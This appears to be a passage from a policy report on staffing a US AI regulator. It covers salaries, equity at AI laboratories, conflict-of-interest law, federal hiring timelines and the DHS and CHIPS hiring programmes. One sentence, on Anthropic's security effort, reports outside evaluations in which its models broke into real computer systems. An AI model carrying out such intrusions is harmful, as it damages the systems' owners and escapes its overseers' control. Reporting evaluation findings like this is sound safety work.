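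In 2025 the board survived an attempt in Congress to merge it into the SEC. Its 2026 budget is about $362 million, roughly 9 percent less than the year before. The SEC has cut the chair's salary by about half and the other members' salaries by about two-fifths.

### Whether higher pay attracts better applicants

Both agencies paid well, but their records can't show who would have applied for lower salaries. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment in Mexico. In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi studied a government programme recruiting about 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest municipalities. The programme advertised the same job at 106 sites, offering 5,000 pesos a month at some, chosen at random, and 3,750 at the others. Applicants then took tests of intelligence, personality and interest in public service.

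The higher wage attracted applicants who scored better on the intelligence test, had earned more in their previous jobs, and were at least as interested in public service as those at the low-wage sites. The programme made its job offers partly at random, so the researchers could also measure how pay affected acceptance. The higher wage raised the acceptance rate from about 43 to 58 percent.

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi estimated from a Mexican recruitment programme that a 1 percent increase in pay would increase the supply of suitable recruits by about 2 percent. If that held for AI specialists, raising the US pay ceiling by 52 percent to $300,000 would more than double the number a regulator could recruit (1.52² is 2.3). This is probably too optimistic, because the Mexican programme was a small employer in its labour market and nobody raised wages to compete with it. AI laboratories can easily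 outbid a regulator for any one person they want to keep.

The SEC's experience provides evidence on whether pay keeps people. GAO found in 2001 that about a third of the SEC's staff had left over three years. Attrition among its lawyers, accountants and examiners reached 15 percent in 2000, more than twice the rate for similar posts across the government. A January 2002 law let the SEC match bank regulators' salaries, and its overall attrition was well below 10 percent in the following years.

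Pay doesn't explain all of the fall in the SEC's attrition, because the technology boom had ended and law firms and banks were hiring fewer people. The Enron scandal may also have made the SEC's work more attractive. But even a modest reduction in attrition would help a growing agency. An agency with 1,000 people and an annual growth factor of 1.4 must hire about 550 people a year at 15 percent attrition, but only 470 at 7 percent, or about one-seventh fewer.

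Better pay also failed to fill all of the SEC's vacancies. In 2003 Congress had to exempt its accountants, economists and examiners from the usual competitive hiring rules because recruitment was still too slow.

Higher pay may put off some of the people a regulator most wants. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, studied the recruitment of village health promoters in Uganda. The job was new, so she could vary what potential applicants expected to earn. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants but also led people to think the job did less good for the community. People who strongly wanted to help others became less likely to apply, although they stayed longer and performed better when they took the job.

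Jobs at a new AI regulator would also be unfamiliar, so applicants might likewise judge them by salary. But even on $300,000, many engineers would earn less than at a laboratory. Someone who gives up a $400,000 salary to join a regulator probably cares about the work, but may be unable to accept half that amount. Pay above the laboratories' would be more likely to attract people interested only in the money.

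A regulator that selects carefully among its applicants could pay more without filling its posts with people who don't care about its mission. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues advertised a new health post in Zambia by emphasizing either career prospects or service to the community. The career advertisements drew less public-spirited applicants on average. Among the most talented, though, the additional applicants were just as public-spirited as the others, and the government hired from this group. These recruits visited more households than those who answered the service advertisements, and child malnutrition fell by a quarter in the areas they served.

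All these recruits worked in poor, mostly rural areas, in jobs very different from testing an AI model. The studies support the general claim that pay changes who applies, but a US agency can't use them to estimate how many machine-learning engineers an extra $100,000 would attract.

### Posts that better pay could and could not fill

A salary scale reaching $300,000 would roughly match what the best-paying US financial regulators offer senior specialists. It would cover the full pay range in both policy advertisements and much of the range for OpenAI's cyber lead. Congress could therefore close most of the gap in cash pay for lawyers, policy analysts, investigators and standards specialists without exceeding the pay it already allows elsewhere in government.

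For engineers who test models, the same pay scale would only reach the bottom of the laboratories' ranges. That might be enough to recruit the first hundred or so, since the British institute hired that many with a wider pay gap. We have less reason to be confident beyond that size. The CFPB had high pay and more money than it used, but it still grew much more slowly than Google had at a similar size. Ordinary salaries might have slowed it further, but NASA grew about as fast as the CFPB on annual appropriations.

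No realistic public salary alone would attract many of the laboratories' leading researchers. Matching the top of OpenAI's reported range would mean paying $685,000, about what the PCAOB's chair earned before the SEC cut the salary. A regulator might justify that for two or three people, but hardly for a whole department. It could instead try to hire such researchers for short periods. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the House hearing that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", in which they would accept lower pay for a year or two rather than for a career.

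These researchers also want things other than salary, and the British institute offers them unreleased models to study and the chance to publish. CAISSI also tests unreleased models, but in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer, and ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Researchers who want to publish, or who remember how quickly the centre's director lost his job in April, may well refuse a post there even if it matched a laboratory's salary.

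## Equity and what could stand in for it

OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, more than three times the top salary in its research job advertisement. A regulator that matched the laboratories' salaries would therefore still pay far less in total. The legal substitutes for equity could help it keep lawyers, analysts and some engineers, but they are worth much less than a typical equity grant at a laboratory.

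### How a grant works

A growing company uses equity to pay people with value it hopes to have later. Shares cost it no cash now, so it can hire more people with the same money. The offer appeals most to candidates who believe in the company, because they expect the shares to be worth more. The shares vest gradually, so anyone who leaves early loses the unvested ones.

Suppose an engineer joins a company and receives 4,000 shares worth $100 each, a grant of $400,000. A quarter of the shares vest at the end of each year. Over four years the company issues no new shares and its value triples, growing by about 32 percent a year.

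| End of year | Share price | Value of the 1,000 shares vesting | Value she would lose by leaving that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $132 | $132,000 | $395,000 |
| 2 | $173 | $173,000 | $346,000 |
| 3 | $228 | $228,000 | $228,000 |
| 4 | $300 | $300,000 | $0 |

If she keeps all her shares, she has $1.2 million at the end of the fourth year. After one year she owns a quarter of the grant, but the remainder is worth almost as much as the whole grant was when she joined. If the price had halved in that year, the remainder would be worth only $150,000, and a rival could easily offer to replace it. Companies usually make further grants over time so that long-serving staff also have shares they would lose by leaving.

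In practice, a growing company issues new shares to investors and staff. If this diluted her stake by 5 percent a year, her shares would end up worth about $977,000. Existing shareholders pay for equity through this dilution, and a public agency has no equivalent group to share the cost.

### The size of it at OpenAI and Anthropic

The $1.5 million average comes from the Wall Street Journal's report on financial data that OpenAI showed to investors. Across roughly 4,000 employees, total stock compensation was about $6 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts that total at 46 percent of revenue, compared with an average of about 6 percent for 18 technology companies in the year before they went public. OpenAI expects its compensation costs to rise by $3 billion a year through 2030.

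Even after inflation, Google paid its employees much less in stock before it listed in 2004 than OpenAI does. OpenAI's average is about six times Google's according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, and about 4.5 times according to *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation* by NCEO, an employee-ownership group. NCEO also points out that an average can hide large differences between employees.

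Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, about $2.6 billion more than a year earlier. Share-based pay accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase and cash pay for $510 million, according to EconoTimes' account of the filing.

Staff at a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, so both laboratories have occasionally arranged sales. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20 percent of the shares of anyone with at least two years' service, capped at $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. A much larger sale in April 2026 let selected shareholders, including current and former staff, sell about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion. Anthropic listed at $83 a share seven months later, so anyone who sold in April received less than a third of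 the listing price.

### Why accounting cost is not take-home pay

*Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reports that figure as a monthly cost per person. Most of it can't have been ordinary wages. Personnel expenses were about $540 million in the first half of 2025. Even if all of that had been cash, adding the $510 million increase gives only about $1.05 billion, a third of the 2026 total.

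The share-based part doesn't show what staff received either. Under US accounting rules, a company generally values a grant on the day it is made and spreads that cost over the vesting period. In the example above, the company would record $100,000 a year, or $400,000 in all, even though the engineer ended up with $1.2 million. If the shares became worthless, the company would still record $400,000 and she would get nothing from them.

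A company can also record the cost of equity pay well after staff have done the work. Anthropic gives many of its staff restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of shares once they meet certain conditions. IBTimes UK reports that if the company had listed on 30 June, it would have recorded $2.9 billion of RSU costs at once for work already done. Those costs were not in the first-half figures.

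Estimates based on the market price are much higher. At $83 a share, employees' options and RSUs were worth $232.5 billion, or nearly $44 million per employee, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*. That figure does not deduct tax or the price staff must pay to exercise their options, and early employees hold a disproportionate share. Mediafax's *Mii de angajați ai Anthropic au devenit milionari peste noapte* reports that options outstanding in 2023 let staff buy shares at an average of 52 cents.

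Nobody outside the company knows exactly how the wealth is divided. Hill.com, which tracks private-company shares, estimates that about 5,100 employees hold at least $1 million each. The research firm Sacra puts the number at about 2,800, even though its count includes former staff. A regulator estimating what a typical recruit would give up should treat both numbers with caution.

### Keeping people before and after a listing

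Start-ups normally make new staff wait a year before the first quarter of their equity grant vests, a rule known as a vesting cliff. OpenAI shortened the wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would abolish it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the change would encourage new staff to take risks without fear of losing their job before they received any shares. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had made a similar change that summer.

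If the engineer in the example left after eleven months, she would get nothing under a one-year cliff but would keep about 917 shares under monthly vesting from the first day. OpenAI therefore made it easier to join and easier to leave within a year. Quartz attributes the change to competition for researchers, who often move between companies and can demand immediate payouts.

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 gave its staff a public market for their shares but limited how quickly they could sell. A lock-up bars most holders from selling for up to 180 days. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that it lasts up to 365 days for the founders and the largest holders. Staff other than the founders could still sell up to 10 percent on the first day. IBTimes UK and Mediafax, both drawing on the filing, say staff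 may sell another 35 percent after the company publishes its 2026 annual results. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* says they can do so after the first quarterly results instead.

After those early sales, most staff must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Mint reports that many of them must then wait 60 days before the first sale, twice the minimum the US securities regulator sets. A 180-day lock-up ends in mid-May 2027, so if a regulator recruited before then, many candidates would hold valuable shares but be unable to sell most of them.

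Staff still have a financial reason to stay after the listing, because they have yet to earn much of their equity. According to Mediafax, option holders had potential gains of about $119 billion on 30 September, of which $73 billion had vested, leaving $46 billion unvested. NDTV Profit reports RSUs covering another 1.03 billion shares, worth about $85 billion at the listing price, for which staff had not yet met the service condition. The unvested options and these RSUs total roughly $130 billion, or an average of about $25 million per employee, although most employees probably have less.

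Andrew Benson, who runs Hill.com, said that Anthropic had seen very little attrition and that staff understood what they could lose by leaving, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. Benson is an outsider, and he gave no attrition rate. It is too early to know whether people will leave once they can sell freely. Some may feel they already have enough money, even if they could earn more by staying.

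Anthropic's equity offer is less attractive to new recruits than it was. The company was worth around $20 billion in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, and about $1.5 trillion at its listing price, counting all options and similar claims. For a grant made at that price to triple, the company would have to be worth $4.5 trillion. A regulator may therefore find it a little easier to compete for people considering Anthropic now than for those who joined in 2023.

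### Why a regulator cannot copy it

A regulator has no owners and no market value, so it can't offer staff equity. It could create a substitute that rises with its success, but any simple measure of success would distort its decisions. Bonuses tied to fines collected would reward investigators for finding breaches, and bonuses tied to the number of models reviewed would reward testers for hurrying.

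The regulator also cannot let staff keep the shares they bring with them. Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for an official to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that affects her financial interests. Those include the interests of her spouse, her minor children and any organisation with which she is negotiating a job. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a wilful violation. A "particular matter" can be a case against one company or a rule for a small group of them, so a safety standard for frontier laboratories would probably qualify.

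According to an official guide, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, the conflict-of-interest rule applies only when the government matter has a close causal link to the employee's financial interest. Holdings in diversified funds are generally exempt, as are small holdings in listed companies. The long-standing limit for company shares is $15,000 when a matter directly involves the company, or about 180 Anthropic shares at $83. OpenAI isn't listed, so its shares don't qualify. The official who appoints an employee can also grant a written waiver if the interest isn't substantial enough to affect her work, but a waiver would be hard to justify for a stake worth millions.

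The rule on spouses could exclude people who have never worked at an AI lab. A security specialist whose husband works at OpenAI couldn't help test OpenAI's models while he held shares in the company, even if she owned none.

Britain and the EU leave more to the employer. British civil servants must declare shareholdings that could conflict with their work, stay out of decisions that could affect those shares, and follow their department's instructions on keeping or selling them. EU officials may not hold an interest in a company under their institution's authority if doing so could impair their independence. In practice, the result is likely to be the same for someone who tests a laboratory's models.

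### What a laboratory employee gives up

Suppose the engineer in the example leaves after two years to join a US regulator. She loses 2,000 unvested shares, worth $346,000 on that day. She must also sell the 2,000 that have vested, or stay away from work that affects the company. If the company's value still triples over the full period, as in the example, the shares she forfeited would have been worth $600,000 two years later.

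A recruit's former employer could let her shares keep vesting. Section 209 forbids outsiders to add to an official's salary, but it lets her stay in a former employer's genuine stock bonus plan. That wouldn't help much at an AI regulator, because section 208 would still bar her from the company's cases. Before she left, the company could instead pay her for the shares she would lose. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that Boeing had not broken section 209 by making such payments to departing executives before they entered government. Ethics rules now generally bar an official from her former employer's cases for two years after a special payment of more than $10,000. A regulator would also struggle to defend an inspector who had just taken a large payment from a company she was to inspect.

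Selling may also be difficult. An Anthropic employee may have to wait for the lock-up to end, and an OpenAI employee may need the company's help to find a buyer. In 2024 OpenAI circulated a document barring former staff who worked for competitors from its share sales, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars*. Under its exit papers, departing staff would also lose access to future sales if they didn't sign a general release of claims against the company. OpenAI has since relaxed its rules, but a private company can still influence when a former employee who becomes an official can sell their shares, and so when they are free to regulate it.

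A certificate of divestiture lets a federal employee who has to sell assets defer tax on the gain. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees federal conflict-of-interest rules, issues the certificate. Under the U.S. Code's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements*, the employee must put the proceeds into permitted investments, mainly US government bonds and diversified funds, within 60 days.

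For example, an employee who bought 10,000 shares at their full value of $3 each and sells them years later at $83 each has a gain of $800,000. At the top federal rate of 23.8 percent on long-term gains, she would owe about $190,000. With the certificate, she can invest the whole $830,000 and pay the tax when she sells the new investments.

Many laboratory employees would benefit less because the certificate covers only capital gains, while staff usually pay ordinary income tax on the value of RSUs when they receive the shares, and often on option gains as well. CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations, gives the example of a Commerce Department employee who can't get a certificate for shares bought with options because the tax law treats the gain as ordinary income. Only government employees and their close family members can use the certificate, and they must have it before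 the sale. A recruit who sells everything before her first day to avoid a conflict therefore loses the tax deferral.

Even someone who gets rid of all their shares may be politically unacceptable. In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost his job as director of the US government's AI testing centre within days of starting. The White House removed him when it realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* adds that Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. A laboratory employee considering a government post now has to weigh the risk of giving up unvested shares and then losing the new job within a week.

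### Public substitutes

The table shows what US law already allows for an engineer paid the 2026 salary ceiling of $197,200. For comparison, the engineer in the example would lose $346,000 in unvested shares if she left her company after two years.

| Substitute | Legal limit | Most she could receive | What she loses by leaving after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention bonus | 25 percent of salary a year, or 50 percent with OPM's approval | $49,300 a year at the 25 percent rate | Future bonuses |
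| Deferred cash, paid as a recruitment bonus at the end of a service agreement | 25 percent of salary for each year promised, up to four years | $197,200 after four years | $98,600 already built up |
| Student-loan repayment | $10,000 a year and $60,000 in total | $10,000 a year | Up to $20,000, which she must pay back |
| Pension | 1 percent of average top salary per year worked, after at least five years | $9,860 a year from age 62 for five years' work | Her pension, though she gets her own contributions back |
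| Fixed-term post | Often two years, with one extension | Her salary | Nothing extra |

A separate cap limits salary plus most bonuses to $253,100 in calendar year 2026, so an engineer at the salary ceiling can receive at most $55,900 in those bonuses, even if OPM approves the higher rate.

Retention bonuses are the quickest to introduce, but an agency normally has to show that the employee would otherwise be likely to leave. That rule favours people who collect outside offers over equally good colleagues who don't. If the agency pays everyone, most of the money goes to people who would have stayed. Paying the full 25 percent to 200 engineers would cost about $9.9 million a year, almost the entire budget of the US testing centre. If that cut attrition from 15 to 10 percent, it would prevent ten departures, at nearly $1 million each. A regulator would do better to reserve bonuses for the few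 people whose departure would stop its work.

Deferred cash is the closest substitute for equity that vests. An employee who has built up three years of a four-year bonus has a strong reason to stay for the fourth. But that reason disappears once the agency pays her. If the agency hired 100 people at once, many might leave together four years later. The bonus may also keep people who have lost interest in the work and are waiting for the money.

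Paying the full $197,200 at once would exceed the annual limit, so the agency would have to spread the payment over about four calendar years. If the engineer left the government, the agency would generally have to pay her the rest after a 30-day break in service, so the bonus would reward her for leaving. Smaller payments each year would avoid this, and so would an exemption from the limit, which only Congress could grant.

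Student-loan repayment requires at least three years' service, so it can reduce early attrition among people with large debts. Those are probably lawyers more than machine-learning researchers, many of whom had funding for their doctorates. Because the benefit depends on debt rather than skill, an engineer who has already paid off her loans gets nothing. The government also forgives the remaining balance on many federal loans after ten years of payments during public service, but borrowers can spend those years at a university or another agency, so this gives them no particular reason to stay at the regulator.

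Pensions mostly influence people who already expect a long public career. Someone who leaves at 30 after five years must wait 32 years for her $9,860 pension, which doesn't rise with prices in the meantime. With 2 percent inflation, it would then buy what about $5,200 buys today. The five-year rule may persuade someone in her fourth year to stay for one more, but it has little effect in a new agency's first two years. Pensions also reward length of service, which is a poor guide to skill in a fast-changing field. British civil servants qualify after two years, and their pensions rise with prices. For an AI Security Institute recruit on the top base salary of £74,605, each year of work adds about £1,730 to the annual pension.

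The most promising candidates for a US regulator may be people who no longer need the money. From mid-2027, many Anthropic staff will be able to sell their shares, and some may be willing to take a two-year post on a public salary. The regulator wouldn't need to match their unvested equity if they had already decided to leave. Having sold their shares, they would also have less at stake in the company's future than when they worked there.

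Fixed-term posts raise attrition by design. Suppose an agency of 300 people has 100 on two-year terms and loses 10 percent of the others each year. Once the first terms begin to end, it must replace about 70 people a year, compared with 30 if everyone had a permanent post. To grow by 40 percent in a year, it would need about 190 hires instead of 150.

Conflict rules would also limit how much each of these recruits could do. Ethics rules normally keep a new official off her former employer's cases for a year unless the agency authorises the work. If she starts negotiating a return to the company three months before her term ends, section 208 keeps her off its cases again. That would leave her nine months out of 24 to work on the company she knows best, though she could work on its rivals for longer if her decisions about them didn't affect it. An agreed right to return would bar her from the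 company's cases for the whole term.

A regulator that hired only people who had become rich at one laboratory might share that laboratory's view of which risks matter. It could limit this by recruiting from several companies and from universities, and by giving permanent staff the final say on each case.

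## Freedom to hire and dismiss

An engineer who accepts a regulator's salary and gives up her shares may still wait months to start work. US agencies took an average of 101 days to fill a post in fiscal 2024, according to OPM data reported by MeriTalk, while a laboratory can probably do it in about half that time. Most of the delay beyond the government's 80-day standard comes after the candidate has accepted an offer, so relaxing the rules for choosing candidates would save less time than it might seem.

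### From vacancy to first day

An AI lab team that needs another engineer often starts with people its members already know, and it can advertise anywhere. In a forum post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, one team invited applications from people with a strong machine learning background and did not require experience in safety work.

A recruiter then speaks to the candidate, engineers give her a practical test, and several future colleagues interview her. The manager can choose her without scoring her against everyone else who applied. Laboratories don't appear to publish their average time to hire. A plausible timetable is a week to the first call, two weeks for the test and interviews, a week to agree the contract, and two to four weeks for her to serve her notice. That comes to 42 to 56 days. SC Media's *Modernizing federal hiring*, an opinion article, calls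 30 days standard in the private sector, but a candidate who must give a month's notice could hardly start that soon.

A US agency has to complete more steps than a private company to fill a competitive post. Before the agency can advertise, a personnel specialist classifies the job by matching a written description of its duties to an occupation and a pay grade. The agency then usually sorts applicants into quality categories. Veterans go ahead of other candidates in the same category, and a manager needs permission to pass over a veteran for a non-veteran. The chosen candidate then goes through a background check, and also needs a security clearance if the work involves secret material.

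OPM's standard hiring roadmap divides its 80 days like this:

| Step | Days allowed |
|---|---|
| Confirm the need, request the hire and review the job description | 3 |
| Decide how to assess applicants | 5 |
| Write and post the announcement | 2 |
| Receive applications | 10 |
| Rate applicants and send the manager a list | 16 |
| Interview and select | 15 |
| Make a provisional offer and get an answer | 3 |
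| Start the background check | 10 |
| Make the final offer | 2 |
| Wait for the recruit to start | 14 |

The roadmap allows 54 days up to the candidate's acceptance and 26 days afterwards. The actual averages were 55 and 46 days, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024). Agencies took 21 days longer than the roadmap allows, and 20 of those days came after acceptance, while they checked the candidate's background and she prepared to move.

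A new regulator could easily take longer to hire than this average. It has no old job descriptions to reuse, so classification may take weeks instead of a day. The average also leaves out failed searches, because OPM's *Time-to-Hire data* counts days per completed hire. Comparisons between agencies are unreliable too. FEDagent's *DHS Needs Better Processes to Hire Priority Staff* reports that some parts of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) start counting when they post a job and others when they receive applications.

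Security clearances can add much more time to hiring, and a Top Secret clearance often takes over six months. An agency can grant interim access or start a recruit on unclassified work, but someone hired to test whether models can help people make biological weapons may have little to do until the clearance arrives. A regulator could save time by recruiting people who already hold a clearance, although the laboratories also want to hire them.

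In May 2025 OPM told agencies to bring the average time to hire below 80 days. The *Merit Hiring Fact Sheet* (2025) lists faster background checks, pools of pre-assessed candidates, and lists of qualified applicants shared between agencies. The 101-day average predates the plan, so it can't show whether these measures have worked.

### What a faster procedure would gain

A long hiring process delays growth, but it doesn't have to reduce the number of people an agency hires each month. An agency of 100 people that doubles in a year with 10 percent attrition needs 110 hires, or about nine a month. If each hire takes 101 days, the agency must have about 30 in progress at any time, compared with 15 if each takes 50 days. The slower agency can match the faster one's monthly hiring if it has enough personnel staff to handle 30 hires at once. Its first recruits would arrive 51 days later, about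 7 percent of a two-year window.

The greater harm may be that candidates who have accepted an offer withdraw while they wait. If 5 percent of those remaining withdrew each week because another employer had approached them, the agency would lose 29 percent over 46 days, compared with 14 percent over three weeks. Those who withdrew would probably be the ones with the best alternatives.

### What a statute could grant

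Congress could give a regulator more freedom in three main ways, and it could combine them.

| Route | What it removes | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-hire authority | Rating, ranking and veterans' preference | Public notice, job classification, the pay scale, background checks and ordinary appeal rights |
| Excepted service | The competitive procedure | Some form of veterans' preference, pay rules and background checks; most non-veterans gain appeal rights only after two years |
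| Separate personnel system | Whatever the law specifies, which may include classification, pay and dismissal rules | Background checks, and the work of designing the system |

Direct-hire authority is the easiest to use because the agency doesn't have to invent anything, but it would reduce the average hiring time only modestly. If it removed all 16 days that the roadmap allows for rating applicants and making a list, the average would fall from 101 to 85 days.

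Some managers don't use the freedom they already have. The Federation of American Scientists found that 26 percent of hiring managers in fiscal 2024 didn't know about the hiring flexibilities available to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* notes that agencies often have discretion over how they carry out OPM's policies. A good personnel office could therefore help a new regulator even without a new law.

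A separate personnel system gives an agency the most freedom to hire and dismiss. Congress exempted the Transportation Security Administration's screeners from ordinary personnel law, and the agency used that freedom within months. DHS had a very different experience with cybersecurity specialists.

### The Cybersecurity Talent Management System

In 2014 Congress let DHS create its own system for hiring and paying cybersecurity staff. The Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS) replaced General Schedule grades with pay based on skills. Managers could also approach people who weren't looking for a job and keep a pool of candidates who had passed the system's assessments.

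DHS launched CTMS in November 2021, nearly seven years later. Nextgov's *DHS Needs a Better Grasp of Its Cyber Workforce, Watchdog Says* (2019) reports that DHS had expected to start in early 2020. It also reports that the department's cybersecurity jobs were spread across about 50 job titles and 12 parts of the department, and that officials had to collect the staffing data by hand. They were designing a new personnel system without a clear count of the people it would cover.

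| Date | Progress of CTMS |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | About 4 hires, with 17 more people in background checks |
| September 2022 | 21 hires, against a goal of 150 offers |
| April 2023 | About 80 hires |
| May 2024 | 189 people on board, from 345 offers |

The early figures come from Nextgov's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent* (2022) and *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023). The last row comes from *Finding 500,000* (2024), the testimony of DHS chief information officer Hysen. He told Congress that DHS had taken too long to launch the system and had missed its early targets.

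A shortage of applicants can't explain the result. DHS received nearly 25,000 applications and hired fewer than one in 100 applicants. By mid-2024 it had nearly 2,000 cybersecurity vacancies and a pool of over 1,000 people who had passed the assessments. Some of them may have lacked the right specialism or found other jobs, and Hysen said that security vetting sometimes determined how long hiring took. The new system had sped up the steps before a manager chose a candidate, but much of the delay came afterwards.

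Hysen described the growth as exponential, and the number of recruits did grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year between April 2023 and May 2024, but the net gain was only 109 people. He also reported two-year retention of 94 percent, compared with 80 percent in the technology industry. CTMS had made only about four hires by August 2022, too few to produce a rate of 94 percent. Hysen probably meant the share of all recruits from the programme's first two years who had stayed, most of whom had joined recently.

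CTMS grew later but still fell short, with several hundred hires against an estimated 2,000, according to FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*, which summarises a DHS inspector general review. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added more than 2,200 people between July 2021 and January 2025, according to Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025). Most of them must have come through other hiring routes, including the slow one that CTMS was supposed to improve on.

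### The CHIPS Program Office

The Commerce Department did much better with more modest powers. The CHIPS Act of August 2022 gave it $50 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research. The department set up two offices within NIST, which also houses CAISI. The CHIPS Program Office handled subsidies for factories, and a smaller office handled research.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *NIST Surpassed Hiring Goals for CHIPS* (2024) found that the two offices had made 149 hires by 11 September 2023, 13 months after the law passed, against a goal of 135 by the end of that month. CTMS made 21 hires in its first 11 months, after seven years of preparation.

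| Office | On staff in January 2024 | Vacancies | Planned size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Program Office | 139 | 43 | 182 |
| CHIPS Research and Development Office | 48 | 54 | 102 |
| Total | 187 | 97 | 284 |

NIST appointed leaders first and let them decide which posts they needed. It used direct-hire authority and a branch of the excepted service, as well as a special power to appoint 25 scientists, engineers and other professionals. Four personnel specialists worked only on CHIPS hiring, three assistants processed the new staff, and three more specialists were available when needed. The seven full-time staff handled about 21 hires each in the first year or so. At the same rate, an AI regulator making 110 hires a year would need five or six full-time personnel staff.

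The inspector general criticised NIST for lacking a full workforce plan that assessed the skills it needed and the risks if it couldn't find them. Officials replied that the work was too urgent, though they required companies applying for subsidies to submit workforce plans. DHS hired slowly even though it fully met 14 of 15 recommended practices when GAO checked its cybersecurity workforce planning. Good planning evidently doesn't guarantee quick hiring. However, the CHIPS audit didn't measure whether NIST had hired the right people.

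The CHIPS offices did at least produce results. By August 2026 the Commerce Department had made awards to 49 projects at 24 companies, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026).

Two programmes are too few to show which legal route is best. DHS needed cybersecurity specialists, many with clearances, while NIST also needed finance and programme staff, who are easier to find. The CHIPS offices also had billions of dollars to distribute and strong political backing. But the difference in timing still matters, because a regulator with a two-year window can't spend years designing a personnel system. Its founding law should give it direct-hire authority from the first day. The regulator could still build a separate system later, or borrow one that another agency already runs.

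### Buying teams and transferring units

A company can recruit many people at once by buying the organisation they work for. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the AI start-up Inflection's roughly 70 employees, who already knew how to work together. It paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models.

A government can do something similar by transferring an existing unit to a new agency. CAISI is an obvious candidate for a US AI regulator. Another might be the CISA staff who, according to Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*, are building a classified system to decide which AI models need government scrutiny. But CISA has already lost about a third of its workforce since early 2025, according to lawmakers, and a transfer would shrink it further.

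Transferred units also bring their old procedures. In November 2002 Congress passed the law that created the Department of Homeland Security from all or part of 22 agencies. FEDagent reports that more than 20 years later, the department's main law-enforcement agencies still recruit separately, compete for the same candidates and don't always accept one another's clearances. A law that creates a regulator from existing offices should therefore put them under one pay and hiring system.

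### Moving staff between tasks

An organisation can expand one kind of work quickly by moving people from another. In early April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

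Assuming steady growth, Anthropic had about 3,250 employees when the effort began, so the 150 engineers were nearly 5 percent of its staff. A regulator of 300 people could move the same share, 15 people, to a new kind of test, but only if enough of its staff had related skills. Moving quickly also didn't ensure that Anthropic worked on the right problem. It acknowledges that the effort missed evaluations by outside organisations, in which its models broke into real computer systems.

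Government can also move people quickly. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Moves Hundreds of Security Staffers to Immigration Crackdown* (2025) reports that in 2025 DHS transferred hundreds of national-security specialists, including cyber staff, to jobs supporting deportations, and said it would dismiss those who refused. Cybersecurity Dive describes the relocation orders as an indirect way of pushing CISA employees out.

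The law therefore already allows fast reassignment, which may hurt a small regulator inside a large department. Congress could let the regulator's director move staff freely within the agency but bar the parent department from taking them without the director's consent.

### Dismissal

Most US laboratory employees work "at will", so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't unlawful, such as discrimination. This makes it less risky to hire someone the company has doubts about. A US agency has similar freedom during a new employee's probation. Afterwards it must normally give the employee 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, and defend its decision before the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) if the employee appeals. GAO estimated in 2015 that removing a permanent employee for poor performance took six months to a year, and sometimes longer.

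In a growing agency, however, most people would still be on probation. If an agency doubles in a year with 10 percent attrition, 55 percent of its staff are in their first year, according to the tenure formula. If it doubles in each of two years and probation lasts two years, 80 percent of staff are on probation. The agency could correct most of its hiring mistakes under existing law if its managers acted before probation ended.

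This also makes a new agency vulnerable to political dismissals. The law behind CTMS sets a three-year probation, so nearly all CTMS recruits were still on probation in early 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed thousands of probationary employees across the government. Nextgov's *CISA works to contact probationary employees for reinstatement after court order* (2025) reports that several CTMS recruits were among them.

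The CHIPS offices also lost staff. 3DTested's *Trump purge hits Chips Act office, two-fifths of staff to be terminated*, citing Bloomberg, reported that they lost about 60 people. Twenty had resigned, and the other 40 were probationary employees who had joined within the previous two years. Both programmes had recruited people with scarce skills and then lost some of them for reasons that apparently had little to do with their work.

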